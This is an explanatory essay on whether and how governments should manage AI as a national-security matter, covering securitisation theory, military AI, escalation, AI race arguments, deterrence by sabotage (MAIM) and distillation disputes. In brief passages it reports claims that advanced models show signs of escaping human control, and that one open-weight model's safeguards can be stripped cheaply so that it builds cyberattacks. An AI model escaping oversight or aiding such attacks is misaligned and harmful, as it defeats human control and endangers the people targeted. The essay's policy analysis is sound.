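# Managing AI's impact on international security: the case for and against treating AI as a security question

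## What does it mean to treat AI as a security question?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for software that does work people once thought needed a human mind, such as recognising faces, translating speech or choosing moves in a game. Armed forces want it for much the same reasons companies do, and they use it to plan operations, pick out targets and guide weapons. Governments have also begun to treat the technology as a whole as a matter of national security, although civilians build and use most of it. Some people think this is overdue and others think it is dangerous, but they often argue about different things, because "AI is a security question" can mean several different things.

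### Three claims that share a phrase

The most modest reading, the military claim, concerns only armed forces. It holds that military uses of AI can affect whether a war starts and how it goes, so states need to manage those uses. Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) make this claim in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, written for the United Nations' disarmament research institute. They expect AI to help commanders decide faster and perhaps follow the laws of war more closely, but they worry about miscalculation, unintended escalation and an arms race. They recommend a regular UN forum, national strategies, legal reviews and training for officers. Even this claim's scope is unclear, because countries disagree about what "military" covers. In some countries, soldiers police borders, fight organised crime and bring relief after floods, so a rule for military AI would cover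 more activities there than in a country whose army only prepares for battle.

The strategic claim is much broader and covers civilian AI as well. It treats AI itself, whoever builds it and for whatever purpose, as a source of state power or a threat to a state's survival. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) is an example. Its contributors discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that could match people across most intellectual work, and ask how a race for it between the United States and China would affect international stability. One question is whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive power.

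Treating AI as a security question also involves claiming that exceptional measures are justified, such as secrecy around research, export controls and emergency powers. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended speeding up the development of AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) places that recommendation among the policies that a security framing can make acceptable.

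None of these claims entails the next. The strategic claim follows from the military one only if civilian AI, or the wealth it creates, can be turned into military power fairly easily. The Chinese company DeepSeek shows why people think so. It offers general-purpose models to the public, and Project Ploughshares' *DeepSeek and the reality check for military AI* reports that Chinese military analysts have claimed the same models can already perform many military functions. Even if the strategic claim is right, exceptional measures need further justification. Schools, ports and the electricity grid all matter to a country's power, and parliaments mostly deal with them through budgets and ordinary statutes. Someone who wants emergency powers for AI has to argue that budgets and statutes would be too slow or too weak, and also that emergency powers would work.

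Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept the military claim in outline but reject the call for exceptional measures. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that people who worry about accidents with everyday AI products should compare AI with nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. They set military AI aside as an exception, though they agree it is "an area of concern." They also urge policymakers to reject nonproliferation, meaning efforts to keep powerful AI in few hands.

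Kapoor and Narayanan say more exactly what they oppose in a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which treats "extraordinary" as a matter of degree. A government's intervention is more extraordinary if it acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who did not cause the harm (such as a company whose model a criminal misuses), or bypasses the normal process of government through emergency declarations or executive orders. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification they demand. People who agree about a policy can still disagree about whether it is exceptional. Export controls, for example, appear on most lists of exceptional measures, but Kapoor and Narayanan call the American controls on AI chips "modest" because countries routinely restrict the export of sensitive goods.

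### Securitisation

Political scientists use the term "securitisation" for presenting an issue as an existential threat so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, scholars of the "Copenhagen School", gave securitisation theory its standard form in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998).

The book grew out of a dispute at the end of the Cold War, which Baele and Thomson recount in *Securitization Theory*. Some scholars wanted security studies to stick to military force, and others wanted to add poverty, migration and the environment. In the 1995 chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver objected to two assumptions that the second camp had taken from the first without much thought: that security exists "out there" before anyone talks about it, and that more of it is always better. Wæver pointed out that calling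 pollution a security problem frames it in terms of threat and defence and gives the state a leading part in the response, which may or may not help with pollution. Wæver also borrowed the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea that some sentences do things as well as describe them. For example, a person makes a promise by saying "I promise". Similarly, an official who declares something a matter of security performs the act of claiming a special right to use whatever means will block the danger.

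In the 1998 version, the process has four parts. A speaker, usually someone with standing such as a minister, an agency or a pressure group, declares that something's survival is threatened. This threatened object (the book's term is "referent object") is most often the state, but it can be an economy, a national identity or even a species. The speaker addresses an audience, which may be the whole public or a small circle of officials, and asks for an exceptional measure, one outside the usual rules.

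The audience can refuse the speaker's claim, and until it accepts both the threat and the remedy, the speaker has made only a "securitising move", a distinction explained in Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025). It is less settled how much must follow before the move counts as a success. Floyd's *Extraordinary or ordinary measures* quotes the book's demanding test, which requires emergency action and actors who break free of rules in their dealings with each other. It notes that many later scholars have questioned whether emergency action should determine success.

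A speech by Bernie Sanders, a US senator from Vermont, illustrates the parts of a securitising move. On 2 December 2026 he told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, lists the threatened objects as the economy, jobs, privacy, democracy, children's emotional well-being and, more broadly, the future of humanity. The audience was Congress. The measure, set out in the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, was a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and a pause in advanced AI development until a federal regulator has written safety rules. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, reports that no vote followed. Only the president can formally declare a national emergency, and the bill had not moved since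 it went to a Senate committee in September. At that point, Sanders had made a securitising move that the audience had not accepted. His case also did not depend on the military claim. A person can want exceptional measures because of what AI might do to workers or humanity, without thinking much about armies.

Someone can securitise AI whether the danger is grave or imaginary, because the term describes only how they talked about it and what the audience then allowed. The word does tend to imply some disapproval. The Copenhagen School mostly saw securitisation as harmful because it narrows political debate and rulers can use it to gain control over an issue. Some critics reply that dangers such as the climate crisis are so serious that governments ought to securitise them.

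Under ordinary regulation, by contrast, a government treats an industry as something it can measure and adjust. It trades safety against cost, convenience and other goods, with courts, budgets and public argument as checks. Most countries handle road safety this way. Critical Legal Thinking points out that traffic kills many more people each year than terrorism does, yet governments have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights.

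Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use two examples to distinguish normal AI policy from policy that requires securitisation. An executive order that President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump later revoked required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results. Drug companies and aircraft makers have similar duties, so such a rule fits within normal politics. A system in which a government or an international agency registered, monitored and controlled every AI model above a certain capability would probably need securitisation first.

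It helps to distinguish what a measure does from how it is adopted. Biden's reporting rule was an ordinary measure, but he imposed it by executive order, one of the shortcuts Kapoor and Narayanan list. Sanders is seeking a drastic measure through an ordinary bill.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also describe a middle way of talking, which they call risk-based securitisation. A speaker who uses it sets AI apart from everyday policy and asks for precautions and safety margins against possible future harm, but doesn't name an enemy or declare an emergency. Their study of American speeches and documents found both this language and the language of threats.

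### What armed forces use AI for

An AI-enabled military system is any military system whose sensing, advice or action depends on AI, from planning software to weapons. Public debate tends to focus on the weapons. Persi Paoli and colleagues note that talks among states also dealt almost entirely with autonomous weapons before the UN General Assembly took up military AI more broadly in a December 2024 resolution.

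Intelligence analysis is one of the less visible uses. Satellites, drones and intercepted messages supply far more material than analysts can look at, and software can sort it and flag, for instance, a column of trucks that was not there yesterday. Decision-support systems go further by analysing information or recommending actions for a person who makes the decision. Such a system might rank possible targets, propose a supply route, or estimate how many civilians a strike would endanger, which a commander has to weigh against the military gain.

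An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. For example, a drone might circle over an area until its sensors pick up an enemy radar, and then dive on it. A drone that a pilot steers remotely is not autonomous, and neither is one that flies itself but waits for a person to choose the target. Decision support differs from an autonomous weapon because a person makes the decision, but the difference looks less sharp when that person has twenty seconds and no information except what is on the screen.

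In cyber operations, AI can search an opponent's software for flaws to attack, or detect intruders and shut them out of a network. Paul Scharre, who studies military technology at the Center for a New American Security, expects AI adoption to be fastest here. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he explained that cyber operations already run at machine speed, while physical warfare has to wait for fuel and transport.

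Early-warning systems are designed to detect attacks, especially missile launches, and alert leaders in time to respond. AI could combine satellite and radar signals and estimate whether an alarm is genuine, including one about a nuclear attack. Armed forces also use AI for routine tasks, such as predicting which engines need repair, moving supplies and building realistic training exercises.

### Control, escalation and stability

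Such a system has a human "in the loop" if a person must approve each action, and a human "on the loop" if it acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. For example, if a gun that defends a ship against missiles fires only when a sailor presses a button, the sailor is in the loop. If it fires unless the sailor stops it, the sailor is on the loop. Either arrangement can fail through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. A sailor might trust a screen that labels an approaching aircraft hostile, for instance, despite hearing a civilian pilot's voice on the radio.

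The remaining terms concern relations between states, and an imaginary case helps to distinguish them. Two nuclear-armed neighbours, Northland and Southland, dispute a stretch of sea. Southland installs AI-guided interceptors along its coast to shoot down drones, meaning only to protect its harbours. Northland cannot be sure of that, and a country safe from drones could also attack more freely. Northland therefore builds a bigger drone fleet, which leaves Southland with more to fear. This is the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps make others less secure and lead them to respond in kind. The political scientist John Herz gave the classic account of it in 1950.

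Escalation means that a conflict grows more intense or spreads. In deliberate escalation, this is the intended result, as when Southland's cabinet orders the navy to sink a patrol boat to show that it will not back down. Inadvertent escalation follows from an intended act whose effect on the other side nobody foresaw. For example, Southland jams a radar to hide its own patrols, unaware that the same radar feeds Northland's missile warning, and Northland's generals take the blackout for the start of a nuclear attack. Accidental escalation, which people often treat as a synonym for inadvertent escalation, follows from an act that nobody intended, as when the software on a Southland drone mistakes a fishing boat for an attack craft and fires.

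But Northland's officers see only that a drone fired. The cabinet may have ordered the shot, a commander may have left such decisions to the software, the software may have failed, or a third country may have hacked it. Ambiguous automation is automated behaviour that an outsider can't attribute to one of these causes over the others.

Strategic stability is the condition in which no side feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. Between nuclear powers, it depends heavily on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Suppose Northland keeps its nuclear missiles on trucks that move around its forests, and comes to believe that Southland's image-analysis software can find every truck. Even if the belief is false, it gives Northland a reason to launch its missiles before it loses them, and that reason could be strong if a Southland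 drone has just fired on a fishing boat. States try to lower such pressure with confidence-building measures, such as notifications, exchanges of information or hotlines, which reduce the risk of war by misunderstanding. A hotline would let Southland tell Northland that the drone had malfunctioned, though Northland would still have to decide whether to believe it.

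## What is the case for managing AI as a security matter?

People who want governments to manage AI as a security matter cite the balance of power, the risk of catastrophe, the danger that rivals will copy or supply important models, and the special abilities of security agencies. These arguments support different policies, and a person can accept one and reject the others.

### Power

The argument from power is that AI may soon give the leading state a large military advantage, and that companies choose what to build, and how fast, with little regard for the balance of power. If both claims are true, governments cannot leave AI to the market. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security makes one of the strongest versions of the first claim, writing that AI promises to revolutionise warfare more fundamentally than nuclear weapons did.

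There is decent evidence for the premise about companies. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, collects some of it in one of the Perry World House essays on the AGI race. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a safety policy that let it relax its safeguards if competitors did. Companies sometimes used to hold a new model back for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically had between a few days and a few weeks to test one.

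The premise about military advantage is weaker. In another of the essays, the Stanford political scientist James Fearon argues that even a very powerful AI would not let a state conquer a nuclear-armed one. North Korea has less than half as many people as South Korea, 7 per cent as many as the United States, and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares a major war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which depends on size, strength and skill, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win such a confrontation if it cares more about the outcome.

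AI would change this only if it made possible either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. The attacker would have to find the enemy's submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stores and destroy them at about the same time, in thousands of steps that nobody could test in real conditions. Even if a defence stopped every missile, the enemy could still smuggle bombs in, much as traffickers smuggle drugs.

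Fearon does think AI could help an army take land from a state without nuclear weapons, or marginal territory from a state that has them. He also mentions a possible Chinese attempt to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Most states have no nuclear weapons, so they still have reason to worry about falling behind in AI. But if Fearon is right, the United States and China have much less reason to race each other to AGI or to strike first.

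Karl Mueller, who writes on deterrence for RAND, notes in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe. A president who wrongly expects a rival's AI to neutralise the country's nuclear forces may still order an attack on the rival's data centres. Governments therefore have to manage AI partly because of what other governments think it can do. This version of the argument holds even if Fearon's objection is right, but it also implies that exaggerated claims about AI are themselves dangerous.

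The contributors disagree most about speed. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, thinks the dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when rivals have to guess at each other's capabilities. She would get through it quickly, with enough openness for governments to track one another's progress through published test results and the amount of computing power in use. Brundage thinks speed is the problem, because competitors in a hurry cut corners on safety.

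Kreps and Brundage also disagree about how soon advanced AI will arrive. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Kreps concedes that a state that opened up while its rival stayed secretive could lose out. That is a serious problem for her proposal, because states have more to gain from secrecy the harder they race.

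It isn't clear that the United States and China have the same goal. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. If so, the argument from power applies better to ordinary military uses of AI than to a race to build AGI.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

One strategy that starts from the argument from power is a form of deterrence that *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI.

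Two imaginary neighbours, Northland and Southland, illustrate how it is meant to work. Northland begins a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Southland fears that Northland will either lose control of the system or keep control and gain an advantage nobody can counter. Either outcome would threaten Southland, so it has a motive to stop the project.

Southland also has the means to stop Northland's AI project, because such a project depends on software, chips, electricity and staff, all of which an enemy can attack. Southland could try covert sabotage, open cyberattacks or, at the extreme, bombing the data centres, with each step carrying a greater risk of war. If these threats work, each country expects the other to stop any attempt it makes to build superintelligence, so neither tries and neither has to attack.

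Hendrycks and colleagues deny advocating attacks on other countries' AI facilities. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, as Cold War strategists did when they wrote about mutual assured destruction. But they also recommend ways to turn that situation into a stable system of deterrence.

One direct reply, *Against racing to AGI* (2025), grants that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down. But if AI projects become very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would rest entirely on the threat of missile attack, which the paper calls "a dangerously unstable situation".

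Mueller's essay suggests that governments would have every reason to weaken a rival's threat to attack their AI industries. The defences it lists include hiding facilities, hardening them, and building spare capacity, some of it in allied countries. Each is a sensible precaution for Northland and weakens Southland's threat.

Mueller also notes that some attacks on AI would cost the attacker very little, so a state might try them even if they were unlikely to succeed. Others would be hard to trace, and therefore hard to deter by threatening retaliation. Northland might not even know whether it had been attacked. Fearon similarly notes that operators of military computer systems may be unable to tell an enemy's intrusion from a malfunction.

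Timing may be the biggest difference from nuclear deterrence. A state that retaliates a day after a nuclear attack still inflicts the punishment it threatened, but sabotage is useless once the rival has superintelligence. Southland therefore has to know how close Northland is, which Mueller expects outsiders to find hard to judge precisely. Deterrence fails if Southland underestimates Northland's progress, but if it overestimates that progress, it may start a war over a project that was years from succeeding.

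Brundage also keeps the threat of force in reserve, but he ties it to safety standards that states would have agreed on beforehand, so Northland would know which acts would bring a response. This is an improvement, but it requires an agreement and a way to check compliance, and states have neither. Without them, MAIM is more convincing as a warning about what frightened governments might do than as a plan for keeping the peace.

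### Catastrophe

Another argument is based on the size of the possible harm. AI might help someone create a pandemic, or people might lose control of an advanced system. Harms on that scale justify using a state's strongest tools, which belong largely to its security institutions, so AI falls within those institutions' responsibilities. Brundage holds a version of this view. Fearon, who doubts the argument from power, also thinks the spread of weapons of mass destruction to individuals and small groups is a bigger worry than a rival's wonder weapons. He writes that if AI let anyone design and release a deadly, highly infectious germ, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try.

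The argument is weak where it infers from a large harm that security tools are the right response. Deterrence works best against states, which have territory to lose and populations of their own that a germ might infect. It does much less against a lone terrorist, and nothing against a laboratory accident. Fearon thinks governments could share an interest in controlling the relevant AI, but he expects them to struggle, because wide scientific access brings great benefits and prohibited work is hard to spot.

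Most of Brundage's proposals are measures a regulator could carry out. He wants common safety and security standards, audits, and a system for tracking the large stocks of computing power that advanced AI needs. Companies and countries that refused could lose access to chips or face sanctions, with military action only in extreme cases. So catastrophic risk can justify very strong measures without making a rival state the main enemy. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) similarly argues that people should take Anthropic's warning about catastrophe seriously, but not use it as an excuse to entrench American companies or escalate rivalry with Beijing.

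Chinese officials have begun to discuss the same danger. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that policymakers there were already preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers described. In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026), which went further. The essay says that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI might develop goals people did not intend and could even threaten human survival. It also warns that military AI shortens the time for decisions and that a machine's misjudgement could quickly escalate a conflict.

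This is good evidence that the language of existential threat has reached official Chinese debate, but it gives little reason to think Beijing accepts the American way of treating AI as a security question. Qing Yuan accuses "certain countries" of stretching the idea of security to cover AI in general, and of using repeated export controls to split the industry. The essay recommends that rivals start with less sensitive work, such as disaster relief and public health, and build trust from there.

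A shorter version, Qiushi's *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026), keeps the warning about human survival but omits the criticism of export controls. The omission probably doesn't reflect a change of position, because the shorter version reproduces only the opening of the essay and links to the rest. Neither version commits the government to restricting Chinese AI companies.

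### Theft and dependence

The third argument is that the state should step in because a country loses its lead if a rival can copy its AI models, and comes to depend on the rival if it uses the rival's models instead. Either outcome weakens the country's security.

The dispute about copying is mostly about distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes millions of requests since at least late 2024, many sent through grey-market resellers that help customers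 get round American companies' regional restrictions.

The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but complain that the six companies broke the terms of use of American services and threatened US "technological leadership". The advisory thus shows three security agencies treating a breach of commercial terms as their concern. The agencies say only that the Chinese government "likely" knew about the copying, not that it ordered it. They also infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the companies' development work, but a count of requests can't show how good the Chinese models would have been without it.

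Some of the dates don't fit either. The agencies write that DeepSeek copied American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The American models they list include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Perhaps the agencies had later updates of V3 in mind, or the end date is wrong. The mismatch is a reason for caution about the details, but it doesn't refute the main accusation.

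China's embassy in Washington had denied similar accusations before the advisory appeared, according to TechRadar. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai see the dispute as a sign that American export controls will increasingly target models and algorithms.

Concern about dependence on Chinese AI is newer. In November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China, published a joint report on Chinese "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and adapt (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The report compares these models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace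 it. The chairs argue that Beijing is subsidising cheap AI to create the same kind of dependence.

American companies use Chinese AI models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that these models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that DoorDash has deployed 25 families of them. DoorDash thinks it would need six months to replace a model embedded in a larger system.

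However, the comparison with Huawei is weaker than the chairs suggest. Airbnb runs its own customised copies of Alibaba's models on servers in the United States and has paid Alibaba nothing. Alibaba can't take those copies back, and the committees agree that running them in the United States greatly reduces the risk that users' data will go to China. But a model might still behave badly in ways that ordinary tests miss, and companies might come to rely on future versions that China could withhold. The chairs note that some new licences already require large users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models.

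The chairs' most alarming evidence concerns cyberattacks rather than dependence. They report that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) can build complete cyberattacks by itself, and that someone could remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They also cite breaches at several large South Korean financial institutions, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. These cases support the argument from catastrophe, or at least from serious harm, but they do little for the argument from dependence, because stopping Airbnb from using a Chinese chatbot would not have protected the South Korean institutions.

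The proposed remedies are fairly ordinary, despite the talk of threats. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairs want an American open-weight programme, better records of which models companies use, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Governments often set such rules for what they buy. In August, the state-run Global Times quoted Chinese experts who called the investigation politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

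Fears of theft and of dependence also lead to conflicting policies. To prevent copying, the agencies advise American companies to give suspected copiers subtly altered answers. To prevent dependence, the chairs want Americans to publish models that anyone can download, which a Chinese company could then study openly.

### Capacity

A last argument is that managing AI requires secret intelligence about rivals, permission to see it, and the power to enforce decisions, so security institutions should be in charge if only they have all three. The NSA, CISA and FBI make a modest version of this case. They recommend that companies and governments pool information, because a campaign spread across many services may not be visible from any one of them. Brundage adds that outside experts at RAND thought the leading AI companies were years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state hackers.

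The word "only" is hard to defend. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation months before the agencies did. The warning signs the agencies list, such as a new account that immediately reaches its maximum usage, appear in the companies' own records. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, judged Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations. The Commerce Department, also civilian, keeps the list of foreign companies that face special export restrictions, which includes Zhipu. Brundage's model for international inspections, the International Atomic Energy Agency, is not an intelligence service either.

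Security agencies are hard to replace for some tasks. They can look for unannounced foreign projects, judge what another government knows, and help companies defend against foreign spies. But their evidence is often secret. The House chairs drew on classified briefings and put part of their report in a classified annex, so the public cannot check that part of the case. A civilian regulator with cleared staff could use the same intelligence and still make its decisions under ordinary law.

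## What is the case against managing AI as a security matter?

Most critics of the security approach accept that AI can be dangerous. They argue that the approach makes some of the dangers worse and draws attention away from others, and that ordinary institutions could do much of the work of managing AI.

### Race talk

One objection is that governments may start an AI race by talking about one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that both the talk and an actual race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could make conflict more likely. They thought the talk had some basis, since companies were already competing for scarce researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

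The feedback works through what each government expects of the other, so a race can develop even if neither wanted one at the start. Suppose American officials say that whoever builds the most powerful AI will dominate the century. Chinese officials conclude that the United States means to dominate, so they spend more and share less. The Americans cite this as proof that they were right and win a bigger budget, and the Chinese respond in turn.

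*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the competition for superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it could count on the other to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, a common model of arms races, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Language matters much more in a trust dilemma because the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do.

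Good evidence supports the American half of the feedback. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American fears of losing that race began in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2019 the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, warned of China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in 2022. Arms Control Today describes a Defense Department strategy that cites Chinese and Russian investment as a reason to adopt AI.

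There is much less evidence that China is racing to build AGI. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI plan, doesn't mention AGI. China also hasn't brought its computing power under central control, which a serious state-led push for AGI would need. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, agree that China does not appear to be racing to superintelligence, though they draw partly on Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also co-wrote the research behind the Transformer article.

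If the critics are right that China has not joined an AI race, the usual American picture of the race is wrong. But their account also weakens the claim that talk of a race creates one, because Americans have talked about an AI race with China for nine years. Rendall and colleagues say only that China may feel compelled to race if the idea takes hold. The most direct evidence of an effect inside China is an anecdote in the Transformer article. A Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said that the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan, which opened with a race for "global dominance", made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

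Companies have used the idea of a race with China to argue against regulation at home. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technology such as facial recognition would make the country fall behind its Chinese competitors. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website opposing a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, on the grounds that the bill would help China take the lead. In 2025 supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws told Congress that the United States would lose to China without the ban, but Congress did not enact it.

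Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it needs three premises: that extra speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow innovation a lot, and that a lead won without safeguards makes the country safer overall. Against the first premise, Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. Contributors to Lawfare add that countries can accumulate dangerous military AI indefinitely, whereas a race has a finish line.

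The shrinking gap supports the opposite conclusion just as well, since a country that is barely ahead may feel it must not delay. Abiri answers that a few months' lead is not worth a permanent loss of safety. Abiri's case against the second premise is weaker, because much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, and AI companies may respond differently from carmakers. The third premise looks the weakest. If dangerous capabilities spread quickly, a country that drops its safeguards will soon face others who have the same capabilities, and it will have less protection against them than before.

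The best reply to the whole objection is that the rivalry is real whatever people call it, and that a lead can give a country room to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country well ahead of its rivals could use part of its lead to make superintelligence safe, and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues point out that this assumes China would refrain from attacking while the United States pulled ahead, and would then either accept American terms or lose a confrontation that did no more harm than Washington could bear. It also assumes that American leaders would want to use their lead for safety.

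The reply is right that changing the vocabulary would not end the rivalry, but that is no reason to exaggerate it. A government can protect its networks and buy better radar without announcing a race for dominance, though it might find the money harder to get. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

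### Secrecy and emergency powers

A security approach also makes the government's decisions harder to see and challenge. Judges need evidence that both sides can examine, legislators need to know what they are funding, and outside researchers need access to models and test results. Secrecy makes it harder for them to get this information, and emergency powers let the executive act before anyone else has had a say.

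Rendall and colleagues expect a race to increase secrecy, which would make it harder for the public to debate the risks. Katzke and Futerman list three main risks of a race to superintelligence: war between great powers, loss of control, and damage to liberal democracy. Part of the worry about democracy is that an American monopoly on superintelligence could give a would-be dictator in the United States the tools for lasting totalitarian rule, which Aschenbrenner wanted the monopoly partly to prevent. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells mention a more extreme possibility, in which a government watches its whole population to detect anyone developing a destructive technology.

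These are warnings about what could happen, and they don't show that security measures for AI have already weakened any court or parliament. Supporters of a security approach can also reply that some secrecy protects the public, since an open hearing about a flaw in power-grid software would help attackers as well as judges. Democracies can check secret work, for example through closed committee sessions and judges who may see classified evidence, and a legislature can make emergency powers expire unless renewed.

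That reply works better for courts and legislatures than for outside researchers. In closed oversight, officials mostly check other officials, and researchers without clearance are left out. This matters more for AI than for submarines, because much of the expertise is outside government and the public uses many of the same models that government does. If a government hides a fault in a widely used model from enemies, it also hides it from hospitals that rely on the model and academics who could have fixed it.

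### What security institutions look for

Agencies whose job is to watch rivals may pay little attention to harms that no enemy causes. These include accidents, lost jobs and violations of people's rights, such as when police arrest someone because software matched the wrong face.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells provide some evidence that institutions do describe AI according to their own missions. They selected 25 American texts, which they call speech acts, from three groups: government bodies, scientific organisations and independent experts, and the press. Each text had to come from someone with authority or influence and through an established channel, such as an official report. For the government texts, they searched departmental websites for documents that explicitly discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, and they included some with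 mixed or contrary views. The press texts came from CNN and *The New York Times*.

They then tagged passages with thirty codes, such as "adversary", "militarization" and "regulation". They drew the first codes from securitisation theory and added others after an initial round of analysis. They then counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times and with "adversary" once. "Militarization" appeared with "adversary" 18 times.

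Government texts that used the language of risk had sharply different tag counts from those that used the language of threat. In Biden's 2023 executive order, regulation accounted for about 20 per cent of the tags and militarisation for less than 2 per cent. In a 2019 report by the commission that Schmidt chaired, regulation accounted for about 3 per cent and militarisation for 11 per cent. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also counted 696 references to China in that report. Scientific organisations mostly described a threat to humanity, but Aschenbrenner described a threat to the "free world" from rivals such as China. Two of the 25 texts didn't present AI as a security issue.

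Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells trace the language of threat to a belief in geopolitical rivalry and to the priorities of military institutions. They think the language of risk comes from administrative bodies that use existing rules to turn unusual worries into routine work. Talk of a threat to humanity comes mainly from scientists who use their expertise to press governments to act. The president's politics may matter too, because most of the threat-based documents date from Trump's first term, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call this evidence inconclusive.

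Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that threat language helps officials bypass normal procedures, take resources from other priorities and strengthen surveillance. Risk language can make insecurity seem permanent, but they still prefer it and hope that governments will eventually deal with AI through ordinary politics.

A study of this kind can't establish those consequences, because it examines what people said, not what governments did next. The article's claims about them rest on earlier scholarship and on reasoning. The study also doesn't show whether any audience accepted the speakers' claims, and securitisation theory requires that acceptance. It is also uncertain why Biden's order and the commission's report are worded differently. They came from different institutions, under different presidents and four years apart, and the order gives instructions while the report gives advice. Any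 of these differences could explain the wording.

The selection of texts is also a problem, because any search for documents about AI and national security will find a lot of security language. The article doesn't list all 25 texts or report whether independent coders agreed on how to code them. All the texts it names predate Trump's second term.

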